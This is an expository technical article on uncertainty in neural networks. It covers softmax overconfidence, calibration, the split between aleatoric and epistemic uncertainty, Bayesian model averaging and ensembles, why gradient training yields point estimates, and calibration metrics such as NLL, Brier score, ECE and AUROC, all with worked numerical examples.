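# Uncertainty in neural networks: why gradient training gives point estimates, and how Bayesian and ensemble methods add what is missing

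## What confidence, calibration and epistemic uncertainty mean

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, often millions. Training sets those numbers so that the function's output fits a collection of examples. A network that sorts inputs into classes usually outputs a probability for each class. Uncertainty quantification in machine learning is the study of how far to trust such probabilities and how to produce better ones. Many of its methods come from Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of the adjustable numbers. Other methods train several networks and compare their answers.

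A neural network can assign a high probability to one of its classes even when none of them is right. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to sort the small clothing photographs of the Fashion-MNIST data set into ten types. They then ran it on close-up photographs of surface textures, which resembled nothing in the training data. The network gave its top class an average probability of 94.25% on the textures and 97.01% on new pictures of clothing, so anyone who saw only the output would have had trouble telling the two apart.

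The effect varies a lot with the network and the input. In the same experiments, a handwritten-digit classifier's confidence on those texture photographs averaged only 27%. For a larger network, which sorts photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories, confidence averaged between 36% and 48% on five sets of pictures from outside ImageNet, compared with 80% on its own test pictures.

High confidence on a wrong answer does harm because people use confidence to decide which predictions to accept. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) write that deployed image classifiers usually accept any prediction above a confidence threshold and abstain on the rest. A wrong answer at 95% confidence then goes through without anyone checking it.

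### From weights to a probability

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, written together as $w$. Given an input $x$, the last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p(y=k\mid x,w)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities are the network's predictive distribution for that input. "Confidence" usually means the largest of them.

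Training needs a score for how badly the current weights do, and this score is the loss. For classifiers it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, averaged over the training examples. A probability of 0.95 on the right label costs about 0.05, and a probability of 0.05 costs about 3. Gradient descent works out how the loss $L$ would change with each weight, moves all the weights a small step $\eta$ in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times:

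$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

Training produces a single list of weights. The loss contains no term for texture photographs or anything else outside the training set, so the network's outputs on such inputs are a by-product of fitting the training data.

The softmax tends to make that by-product look confident. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed this to the exponential, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. If nine of ten classes have equal logits and the tenth class's logit is 5.1 higher, the tenth class gets a probability of 95%. Doubling every logit raises that to 99.97%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise and 92% on images of printed letters.

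ReLU networks, a common type, are built from units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so each logit is a piecewise linear function of the input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost every input, scaling it up indefinitely makes the top probability tend to 1. The scaled input eventually stays inside a single linear piece, where the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the distance. The result requires that no two classes have identical slopes in that piece. Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not directly cover photographs, but it shows that a probability near 1 can come from the geometry of the function, even without evidence for the prediction. The paper also proves that radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade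 with distance from the training points, give all classes nearly equal probability far from those points.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that a picture of a digit got a higher top softmax probability than a picture of a letter about 85% of the time. The ranking was therefore informative, even though a reader who took the 92% at face value would have been badly misled.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A calibrated classifier is right on about 95% of the predictions it makes with 95% confidence. The clothing network of Tang and colleagues came fairly close on new pictures of clothing, with an average confidence of 97.0% and an accuracy of 93.1%. On textures, its average confidence was 94%, but its accuracy was necessarily zero because textures are not garments. Calibration therefore depends on the inputs as well as the model, and good calibration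 on one population of inputs does not guarantee it on another. Calibration alone also does not make a model useful. A program that gives each of ten garment types a 10% probability for every picture is perfectly calibrated if the types are equally common, but it cannot tell them apart. Several metrics summarize the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies in one number.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

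A probability of one half can reflect either a random outcome or a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a probability of 50%, as they would for the coin. A dictionary would settle what the word means but wouldn't help predict the coin flip.

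Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, so more examples of the same kind do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right predictive distribution, and more data or a better model could reduce it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, separates them using the true distribution of the label given the input. Someone who knew that distribution exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty, even if several classes were still possible.

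On this account, the 95% confidence on a texture photograph is wrong because it leaves out epistemic uncertainty. The training data contain no information about how to classify such a photograph, and the network's output has no separate measure of that lack of information.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the features and the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when an analyst measures one feature of each object but separate cleanly when she measures a second. With one feature, the uncertainty from the overlap is aleatoric. Adding the second removes it but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the model has more to fit and needs more data. The choice of model has a similar effect. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can sometimes find structure in what a simpler one treats as noise. In *Uncertainty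 quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split a modelling convention rather than an intrinsic property of the data. A claim that some fraction of the uncertainty is irreducible therefore means little unless it specifies the inputs and the class of models.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into two parts. The first is uncertainty about whether the chosen class of models contains a good predictor, and the second is uncertainty about which model in the class predicts best. They argue that neural networks are flexible enough to make the first part small, at least if the data keep coming from the same source. The second part tends to be large for networks, especially when data are sparse.

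### Prior, posterior and the model average

Bayesian statistics represents this second part as a probability distribution over the weights. Before seeing any data, the analyst chooses a prior $p(w)$, which says how plausible each setting of the weights is. The training data $D$ then turn it into a posterior by Bayes' rule:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The likelihood $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability that a model with weights $w$ assigns to the training labels. For independent examples, it is the product of the probabilities assigned to each label. The loss is built from the logarithms of these probabilities, so weights with a low loss have a high likelihood. The denominator in Bayes' rule only scales the posterior so that it adds up to one. If the posterior is spread over functions that disagree, rather than concentrated on nearly identical ones, the data have not determined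 which function is right.

To predict, a Bayesian uses every setting of the weights and gives each its posterior probability as its share:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

This is the Bayesian model average. Suppose only two settings of the weights fit the clothing pictures, they fit equally well, and the prior favours neither. Each then has a posterior probability of one half. On the texture photograph, one setting gives "coat" a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05, so the average is 0.50. Ordinary training would have found only one of the two settings and given either 0.95 or 0.05. A point estimate is a single setting used as if it were known to be right. The lecture notes *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* also apply the term to the softmax output, because it comes from one setting of the weights and other settings that fit the data could give different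 probabilities.

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a modern network, so practical methods replace it with a plain average over a finite number $M$ of weight settings, called members.

Averaging hides epistemic uncertainty, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman show with the coin example again. Suppose one person knows for certain that a coin is fair, while another knows nothing about its bias and treats all biases as equally likely. Both arrive at a probability of one half for heads, so that probability doesn't show how much each of them knows about the coin. To recover the epistemic uncertainty, one has to look at the members before averaging them.

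### Splitting the uncertainty of one prediction

The usual way to do this runs through entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

The unit is the bit. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even choice between two classes has 1 bit. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, reasoned as follows. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. Now fix the weights at one setting. Whatever entropy remains cannot come from ignorance of the weights, so its average over the settings measures the aleatoric part, and the epistemic part is the difference. With $p_m$ for the prediction of member $m$:

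$$H\Big[\frac1M\sum_{m}p_m\Big]=\frac1M\sum_{m}H[p_m]+I(y;w)$$

Total entropy equals the average entropy of the members plus member disagreement, $I(y;w)$, which is the mutual information between the output and the choice of member. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes this second term as how much knowing the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label.

Three members and two classes are enough to see it work:

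| Probability of the first class, by member | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Average member entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.5, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the second row, the two confident members have an entropy of 0.08 bits each and the undecided one has 1 bit. Their mean is 0.39 bits, which leaves 0.61 bits for disagreement. The first two rows have the same average prediction and the same total, so only the split shows that the members in the first row agree on a 50% prediction while those in the second contradict each other. In the third row, all three members are confident and wrong, yet there is no disagreement to measure, so the method depends on having members that differ where the data allow different predictions.

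In the coin example, the person who knows the coin is fair gets 1 bit of average member entropy and no disagreement, while the person who knows nothing about it gets 0.72 bits of average member entropy and 0.28 bits of disagreement. A disagreement of 0.28 bits is rather low for complete ignorance. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, and Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, doubt that the two terms reliably measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as they are usually called.

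The mutual information also has a meaning in terms of prediction error, which the lecture notes derive. Let $q$ be the distribution that someone reports, $\bar p$ the model average, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse $q$ predicts than $p$ when $p$ is true. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_w\,\|\,q)\big]=I(y;w)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

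The second term is zero when $q=\bar p$, so the model average is the best single answer to report. Its expected shortfall is $I(y;w)$. We assume here that some setting of the weights is the true one and that the posterior accurately represents our beliefs about which one it is.

Depeweg and colleagues tested the split on small problems where they knew the answer. In one, they drew 750 points from a noisy curve, most of them in three clusters, and fitted a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The epistemic term was high where points were scarce, but total entropy did not identify those regions. They then used each quantity to choose which new points to label. After 150 rounds, choosing by the epistemic term had given better predictions on two of three toy problems and about equal ones on the third. These problems had at most a handful of input dimensions, far fewer than photographs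 have.

When the output is a number, as in forecasting a price, variance takes the place of entropy. If member $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ with variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[y\mid x]=\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2+\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

The variance of an ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' variances, which is the aleatoric part, plus the variance of their mean predictions, which is the epistemic part. If three members predict 10, 12 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the aleatoric part is 1 and the epistemic part is about 2.67.

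Someone adding uncertainty estimates to a network usually begins by measuring the single network's calibration on held-out data and correcting it. If that is not enough, they obtain several predictions per input, from an ensemble or from a distribution over the weights, and compute the total uncertainty and the disagreement among the predictions. They then test whether these numbers rise on inputs where the model fails, and decide at what level of uncertainty the system should abstain, ask a person or collect more data.

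## Why gradient training returns one function and no measure of doubt

Gradient descent ends with one set of weights, even if other sets fit the training data equally well. A model with two weights and one training example is small enough to show by hand what this leaves out.

### Many solutions, one returned

Let the model predict $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and let the only training example be the input $(1,1)$ with the target 2. The output is a number, so a natural loss is the squared error:

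$$L(w)=(w_1+w_2-2)^2,\qquad \nabla L(w)=2\,(w_1+w_2-2)\,(1,1)$$

The two entries of the gradient are always equal, so every step changes both weights by the same amount. Starting from $(0,0)$ with a step size of 0.1, the weights move to $(0.4,0.4)$, then $(0.64,0.64)$, then $(0.784,0.784)$, and continue towards $(1,1)$, where the loss is zero. For the new input $(1,-1)$, the trained model predicts $1-1=0$.

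Nothing in the data supports that prediction of 0. Every setting of the form $w=(1+t,\,1-t)$ fits the example exactly and predicts $2t$ at $(1,-1)$, which can be any number. Moving the weights parallel to this line of solutions does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction, and gradient descent changes the sum of the weights but preserves their difference. The prediction at $(1,-1)$ equals that difference, so it keeps its starting value of 0. Starting at $(3,0)$ would have led to $(2.5,-0.5)$, which also fits the example exactly but predicts 3.

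A Bayesian analysis of the same problem retains the uncertainty in the undetermined direction. Suppose the prior makes the two weights independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The example fixes their sum at 2 but does not constrain their difference, which keeps its prior variance of $1+1=2$. The prediction at $(1,-1)$ is that difference, so it has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The prediction at $(1,1)$ is the sum, so it has mean 2 and standard deviation 0. Gradient descent also predicts 0 and 2, but does not show that the data determine only the second value.

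Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, doesn't supply a measure of doubt either. Training with this penalty is equivalent to placing a Gaussian prior on the weights and finding their single most probable setting, the MAP estimate. The penalised loss has one lowest point, near $(1,1)$ if the penalty is small, so the solution no longer depends on where training starts. The prior's width in the undetermined direction, which produced the 1.41, doesn't affect the result.

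The same thing happens in every linear model with fewer examples than weights. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, show that with a loss such as the squared error, gradient descent that reaches zero loss ends at the solution closest to its starting point. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights can only move in directions that those inputs span. This is also true when each step uses a mini-batch, a small random selection of the examples. Other training algorithms end at other solutions, and for some, the step size also affects which one. A prediction in a direction the examples don't determine therefore depends on the starting point and the algorithm, and neither is evidence about the world.

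Deep networks are not linear in their weights, and nobody has an equally simple description of where their training ends. But they have the same freedom, and networks trained from different random starts end as different functions, which ensembles exploit. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) examines how this freedom changes with width by sampling from the posteriors of ReLU networks. In the wider networks, the distributions of individual weights were closer to the prior, and the sampled functions varied more. Part of this difference may come from the sampler, which can get stuck in a narrow network when every hidden unit outputs zero and the gradient vanishes. For a positive input and $M$ hidden units with symmetrically distributed weights, all the units output zero with probability $2^{-M}$, which is a quarter for two units and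 about one in a thousand for ten.

### Confidence grows with training time

The usual loss for classifiers often has no minimum. Suppose a linear classifier's weights put every training example in its correct class. Doubling the weights leaves every answer correct and makes each one more confident, which lowers the loss. Each further doubling lowers it again, and the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit.

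Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how gradient descent behaves in this situation. They assume that a linear classifier can separate the training data, that the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does, and that the step size is fixed and small enough. From any starting point, the weights after $t$ steps are then

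$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t)$$

Here $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin solution, which places the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every data set and otherwise grows no faster than $\log\log t$. The direction of the weights therefore converges, while their length keeps growing like $\log t$. The same holds for softmax classifiers with more than two classes on almost every separable data set.

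One weight and one example make the consequence plain. Let the model give the positive class the probability $\sigma(wx)=1/(1+e^{-wx})$, and let the data be a single positive example at $x=1$. With very small steps, gradient descent follows a differential equation whose solution from $w=0$ is easy to write down:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{1}{1+e^{w}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w+e^{w}=t+1$$

Solving for $w$ at several training times gives the following values.

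| Training time $t$ | Weight $w$ | Probability of the positive class at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 61% |
| 10 | 2.18 | 90% |
| 100 | 4.57 | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 99.99% |

The evidence is the same in the last four rows: one positive example. Only the length of training differs.

With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1 on the weight, the Bayesian answer is about 59%. Before the example, it is 50% because the prior is symmetric. The example multiplies the prior density of each weight by $\sigma(w)$, so the new probability is the prior average of $\sigma(w)^2$ divided by the prior average of $\sigma(w)$, or $0.293/0.5=0.587$. Changing the prior's standard deviation to 10, which makes very steep classifiers plausible from the outset, raises the answer to about 92%. But once the analyst has chosen a prior, the answer is fixed, and more computing time only makes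 the calculation more precise.

At this input, a point estimate can come close to the Bayesian answer. The MAP estimate under the unit prior is $w=0.40$, which gives a probability of 60%, and unpenalised training passes through that weight at $t\approx0.9$. So weight decay and early stopping both remove most of the excess confidence here, provided the penalty or stopping time is well chosen.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network without weight decay, and for far longer than usual, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

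| Passes through the training data | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the last layer's weight vector | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |

As training continued, the network made fewer mistakes on held-out photographs, but its loss on them more than doubled as it became much more confident in the remaining mistakes. If nearly all of that loss came from the misclassified photographs, it averaged about 4 on each of them after 50 passes and about 13 after 4,000. A loss of 4 corresponds to a probability of between 1% and 2% on the correct label, and a loss of 13 to about two in a million.

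Soudry and colleagues conclude that practitioners should use the error rate rather than the validation loss to decide when to stop training, because the loss can rise without the classifier getting worse. This is sensible for someone who uses only the predicted class, but someone who acts on the probabilities needs to watch the loss, which reflects how confident the mistakes are. The theorem covers linear classifiers and only restricted cases of deep ones, such as a network in which one layer trains while the pattern of active ReLU units has stopped changing. The CIFAR-10 run illustrates the result for a complete deep network but does not prove it.

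Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that the excess confidence can be permanent. In their setting, the labels are partly random, so no classifier could be certain of them, but the inputs have so many dimensions that a linear classifier still fits every training label. They measure calibration error as the average squared difference between the model's probability and the true one. When gradient descent runs to convergence, this error stays above a positive constant and the expected loss on new data grows without bound. If training stops early, at a well-chosen time, the model's probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of training data grows. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem shows that a good stopping time exists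 but not how to find it.

Stopping early also has much the same effect as weight decay. Wu and colleagues match each stopping time to a penalty strength and show that the ratio of the two resulting weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and that the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. The best time to stop depends on the purpose. In a model of regularised logistic regression, *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) finds that calibration error and refinement error, the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration, are lowest at different amounts of regularisation. The setting that minimises the total loss is therefore a compromise between them.

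### Confidence grows with distance from the data

The one-weight classifier has another problem that a better stopping point cannot fix. The MAP estimate of 0.40 gives a reasonable 60% at the training input $x=1$, but it gives 98% at $x=10$, where there are no data. Any positive weight gives a probability near 1 if $x$ is large enough.

ReLU networks behave the same way, by the theorem of Hein and colleagues that the probability of one class tends to 1 along almost every ray out from the origin. The proof explains why this is so hard to avoid. A ReLU network cuts the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and inside each region its logits are a linear function $Vx+a$. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never come back to it. After finitely many crossings the ray must therefore stay in a single region for good. Write $v_k$ for the row of $V$ that belongs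 to class $k$, and let $k^*$ be the class whose logit rises fastest along the ray. At the point $\alpha x$, the softmax gives that class the probability

$$p(k^*\mid\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*}e^{\,\alpha\langle v_l-v_{k^*},\,x\rangle+a_l-a_{k^*}}}$$

Each inner product in the exponents is negative, so as $\alpha$ grows the sum shrinks to nothing and the probability tends to 1.

The argument covers convolutions, pooling and residual connections as well as fully connected layers, because they all keep the network piecewise linear. It assumes that no two rows of $V$ are identical, and "almost every" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the steepest rise. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to lower a network's confidence, only slows the approach to 1.

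The theorem assumes unbounded inputs, but pixel values have an upper limit, so Hein and colleagues tested how much that limit protects against overconfidence. They took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. They then moved the enlarged pixel values back into the valid range. Each network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images. All three had been trained with weight decay, so that penalty did not prevent high confidence on noise.

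Training networks directly against overconfidence helps more, but it has limits. The same researchers trained networks to give every class an equal probability on noise images and on the nearby variations that made the networks most confident. On CIFAR-10, this lowered average confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest value possible with ten classes. The theorem still applied, though, and multiplying the pixels by a median factor of 45 raised these networks' confidence to 99.9% too.

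The theorem may not hold for a network that is not piecewise linear. Layer normalisation rescales the internal activations for each input to a standard size, so the output no longer scales with the input. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues that one such layer is enough to keep a network's outputs bounded far from the data. Bounded logits can still produce a confident answer, because the softmax gives one class a high probability even when its logit is only modestly larger than the others.

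In the one-weight problem, averaging over the posterior gives 59% at the training input, $x=1$, and 67% at $x=10$. The probability never rises above 67.5%, however large $x$ gets, because that is the posterior probability that the weight is positive. Bayesian corrections to trained networks are meant to limit confidence far from the training data in the same way. No single weight can match both averages, because the one that gives 59% at $x=1$ gives 97% at $x=10$.

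### What a proper scoring rule guarantees

One might object that the softmax output is already a probability and that training rewards accurate probabilities. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected score is best when the reported probability equals the true one. If 70% of cases of a certain kind are positive, a model that reports $q$ has an expected loss of

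$$-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q)$$

and this is lowest at exactly $q=0.7$. With unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities and an optimiser that finds the minimum, training would therefore produce the true probabilities wherever inputs occur.

With limited data, the loss compares the model's predictions with the training labels instead of the true probabilities. Suppose ten patients have identical records and seven of them have a disease. The loss on these ten is lowest when the model predicts a probability of 0.7, the fraction who have the disease. Now suppose each record differs in some irrelevant detail, as real records do. An overparameterised network has enough weights to treat every patient separately, so the loss is lowest when it predicts 1 for the seven and 0 for the other three. Cross-entropy is still a proper scoring rule, but each distinct input now has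 only one label, so a network that can memorise the labels minimises the loss by predicting them with certainty.

A model that is too rigid can be miscalibrated even with plenty of data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) points out that minimising a proper loss does not guarantee calibration even for logistic regression. But it also notes some evidence that the newest deep networks of its time were surprisingly well calibrated straight after training, although their predictions were usually far from the true probabilities.

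*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) offers a partial explanation. It found that deep networks are often very well calibrated on their own training set throughout training, and that the additional miscalibration on new data stayed below the ordinary generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. A network with enough data to perform equally well on both should therefore be well calibrated on new data too. This is an observed regularity, and the paper leaves its exact scope open. The bound also allows large miscalibration when data are scarce, because the gap is then wide. After 4,000 passes, the CIFAR-10 network of Soudry and colleagues had no training errors and an error rate of 8.9% on held-out photographs. If training on cross-entropy continued forever, its confidence in every prediction would approach 100%, and its calibration error on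 new data would approach its error rate.

Calibration on new data from the same source also does not solve the two-weight problem. If every future input resembled $(1,1)$, the solution that predicts 0 at $(1,-1)$ and the one that predicts 3 would score equally well. A scoring rule can compare them only on inputs with observed outcomes.

### Training noise as a posterior sampler

Another objection is based on the randomness in training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a mini-batch, so its steps are noisy and the weights keep moving around a minimum instead of settling. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) draws the strong conclusion that someone who trains a network with SGD may be performing approximate Bayesian inference without realising it.

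The idea has a precise version. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, study SGD with a learning rate $\eta$ that stays constant. They assume that the gradient noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is roughly the same everywhere near the minimum, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss near the minimum is a quadratic bowl that curves upwards in every direction. The weights then settle into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum. For a single weight, with $N$ training examples, batches of size $S$, curvature $A$ and gradient variance $C$ per example, the two variances to compare are

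$$\text{SGD: }\ \frac{\eta\,C}{2SA}\qquad\qquad\text{posterior: }\ \frac{1}{NA}$$

They are equal when $\eta=2S/(NC)$, which gives a learning rate of 0.004 for 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and a gradient variance of 1. At that rate, the values the weight takes during training are samples from the posterior.

With many weights, a single learning rate applies to every direction, so it can match the posterior only on average. An exact match requires multiplying each gradient by the inverse of the noise covariance, a matrix with n² entries for n weights. Mandt and colleagues tested the theory on small regression problems and found that the spread of the SGD weights closely matched the prediction.

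In overparameterised models, the assumptions fail where the uncertainty is greatest. For example, the earlier model with two weights could be trained on two measurements at $(1,1)$, 1.8 and 2.2, instead of its single example. SGD that uses one measurement at a time would then make the sum of the weights fluctuate around 2. But both gradients point along $(1,1)$, so the difference between the weights would never change. The training noise would therefore give the prediction at $(1,-1)$ no spread, although its posterior standard deviation is still 1.41. Mandt and colleagues note that SGD has no spread in directions where the gradient noise is zero, and suggest adding a little artificial noise in all directions. If a model fits every example exactly under squared error, each example's gradient is zero at the solution, so the gradient noise disappears altogether.

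Later work has tried to do without the assumption that the loss around a minimum is shaped like a quadratic bowl. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, say this assumption is false in general because the minima of real networks are flat in many directions. They model the late stage of training as slow diffusion through a porous material, and in their experiments the weights did drift more slowly than ordinary random motion would predict. In their account, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior, which is the posterior with its likelihood raised to a power that makes it narrower or wider. SGD can settle only in regions it can reach in a realistic amount of time. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the temperature of such a posterior rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. Gradient descent on the full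 data set is the zero-temperature limit, where the posterior has no spread.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, argue that training real networks probably does not sample from the Bayesian posterior. Gradient noise is stronger in steep directions than in flat ones, which distorts the distribution even in a simple bowl-shaped region of the loss. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that adds equal noise in all directions, approaches the posterior in principle, but would take unrealistically long for deep networks. Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker claim more plausible, that the probability of training ending in a given region of good solutions is proportional to the region's volume under the prior. They found that a network trained to overfit occupied a smaller volume than one that generalised well,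 which is consistent with this claim but does not establish it.

Reducing the noise does not make a sampler agree with gradient descent either. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the result can depend on which limit is taken first, zero noise or unlimited time. In the two-weight model, noiseless descent preserves the initial difference between the weights, but even a small amount of noise in that direction would eventually erase it.

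Even if SGD sampled the posterior perfectly, the saved weights would still be only one sample, and we can't tell how wide a distribution is from one sample. In the two-weight model, that sample might predict 1.2 at $(1,-1)$, and we couldn't tell from it that a prediction of $-0.9$ was at least as likely.

Most training runs also lower the learning rate as they go, which removes most of the jitter before the end. The variance of the weights is proportional to the learning rate in Mandt and colleagues' formula. Hein and colleagues, for example, divided their learning rate by ten three times during each run, which by that formula shrinks the variance a thousandfold. The saved weights then lie very close to a minimum of the penalised loss, which is a MAP estimate or a local version of one. Estimating a spread from training itself requires several sets of weights, either saved at intervals while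 the learning rate is still high or collected from separate runs.

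## Measure and correct the single network first

Some networks need only a correction that takes little computation, and an ensemble or a Bayesian method is worth the extra computation only if it does better than the corrected network. To compare them, an analyst sets aside labelled examples not used in training and divides them in two. She fits the correction on one part and computes the metrics on the other, so that she doesn't evaluate the correction on the same labels she used to fit it. Then she repeats the measurement, without refitting, on labelled data that differ from the training data, such as images from another hospital or blurred copies of the test images.

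### Four metrics

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the usual training loss, computed on held-out examples:

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k\big(p(k\mid x_i)-\mathbf 1[y_i=k]\big)^2$$

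NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, but NLL penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A probability of one in a million on the correct label adds 13.8 to the NLL sum, about as much as 270 correct predictions at 95% confidence. The same mistake adds at most 2 to the Brier sum. A few mislabelled test examples can therefore dominate NLL.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. It groups predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

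$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The result depends on how the predictions are binned. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have 94% confidence and are right 98% of the time, while the other half have 98% confidence and are right 94% of the time. Both halves are off by four points, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 96%, so its measured error is zero. Narrower bins reduce this cancellation but hold fewer examples, so chance adds more error. A perfectly calibrated classifier with ten predictions per bin, all at 90% confidence, has an expected ECE of 0.07. With a thousand per bin, it is below 0.01. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, warn that ECE estimates can be strongly biased and that many variants exist. They use 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions,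 while other researchers use 10 or 15 bins of equal width, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures ranking. Let $c^+$ be the confidence of a randomly chosen correct prediction and $c^-$ that of a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(c^+>c^-)+\tfrac12P(c^+=c^-)$$

An AUROC of 1 means that every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The same formula can measure how well confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The 85% that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported for digits against letters was an AUROC of 0.85.

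A two-class example shows how the four metrics differ. Half the inputs are easy and half are hard. Three networks each classify 95% of the easy inputs and 65% of the hard ones correctly, and differ only in their confidence.

| Confidence on easy and hard inputs | NLL | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 0.500 | 0.320 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 95% and 65% | 0.423 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.73 |
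| 99% and 90% | 0.557 | 0.339 | 0.145 | 0.73 |

ECE can't distinguish the first network, whose confidence never varies, from the second, and AUROC can't distinguish the second from the third, which is badly overconfident. NLL and the Brier score correctly rank the second network best, but they don't show what is wrong with the other two. They also rank the third network worst, although its overconfidence is easier to correct than the first network's constant confidence.

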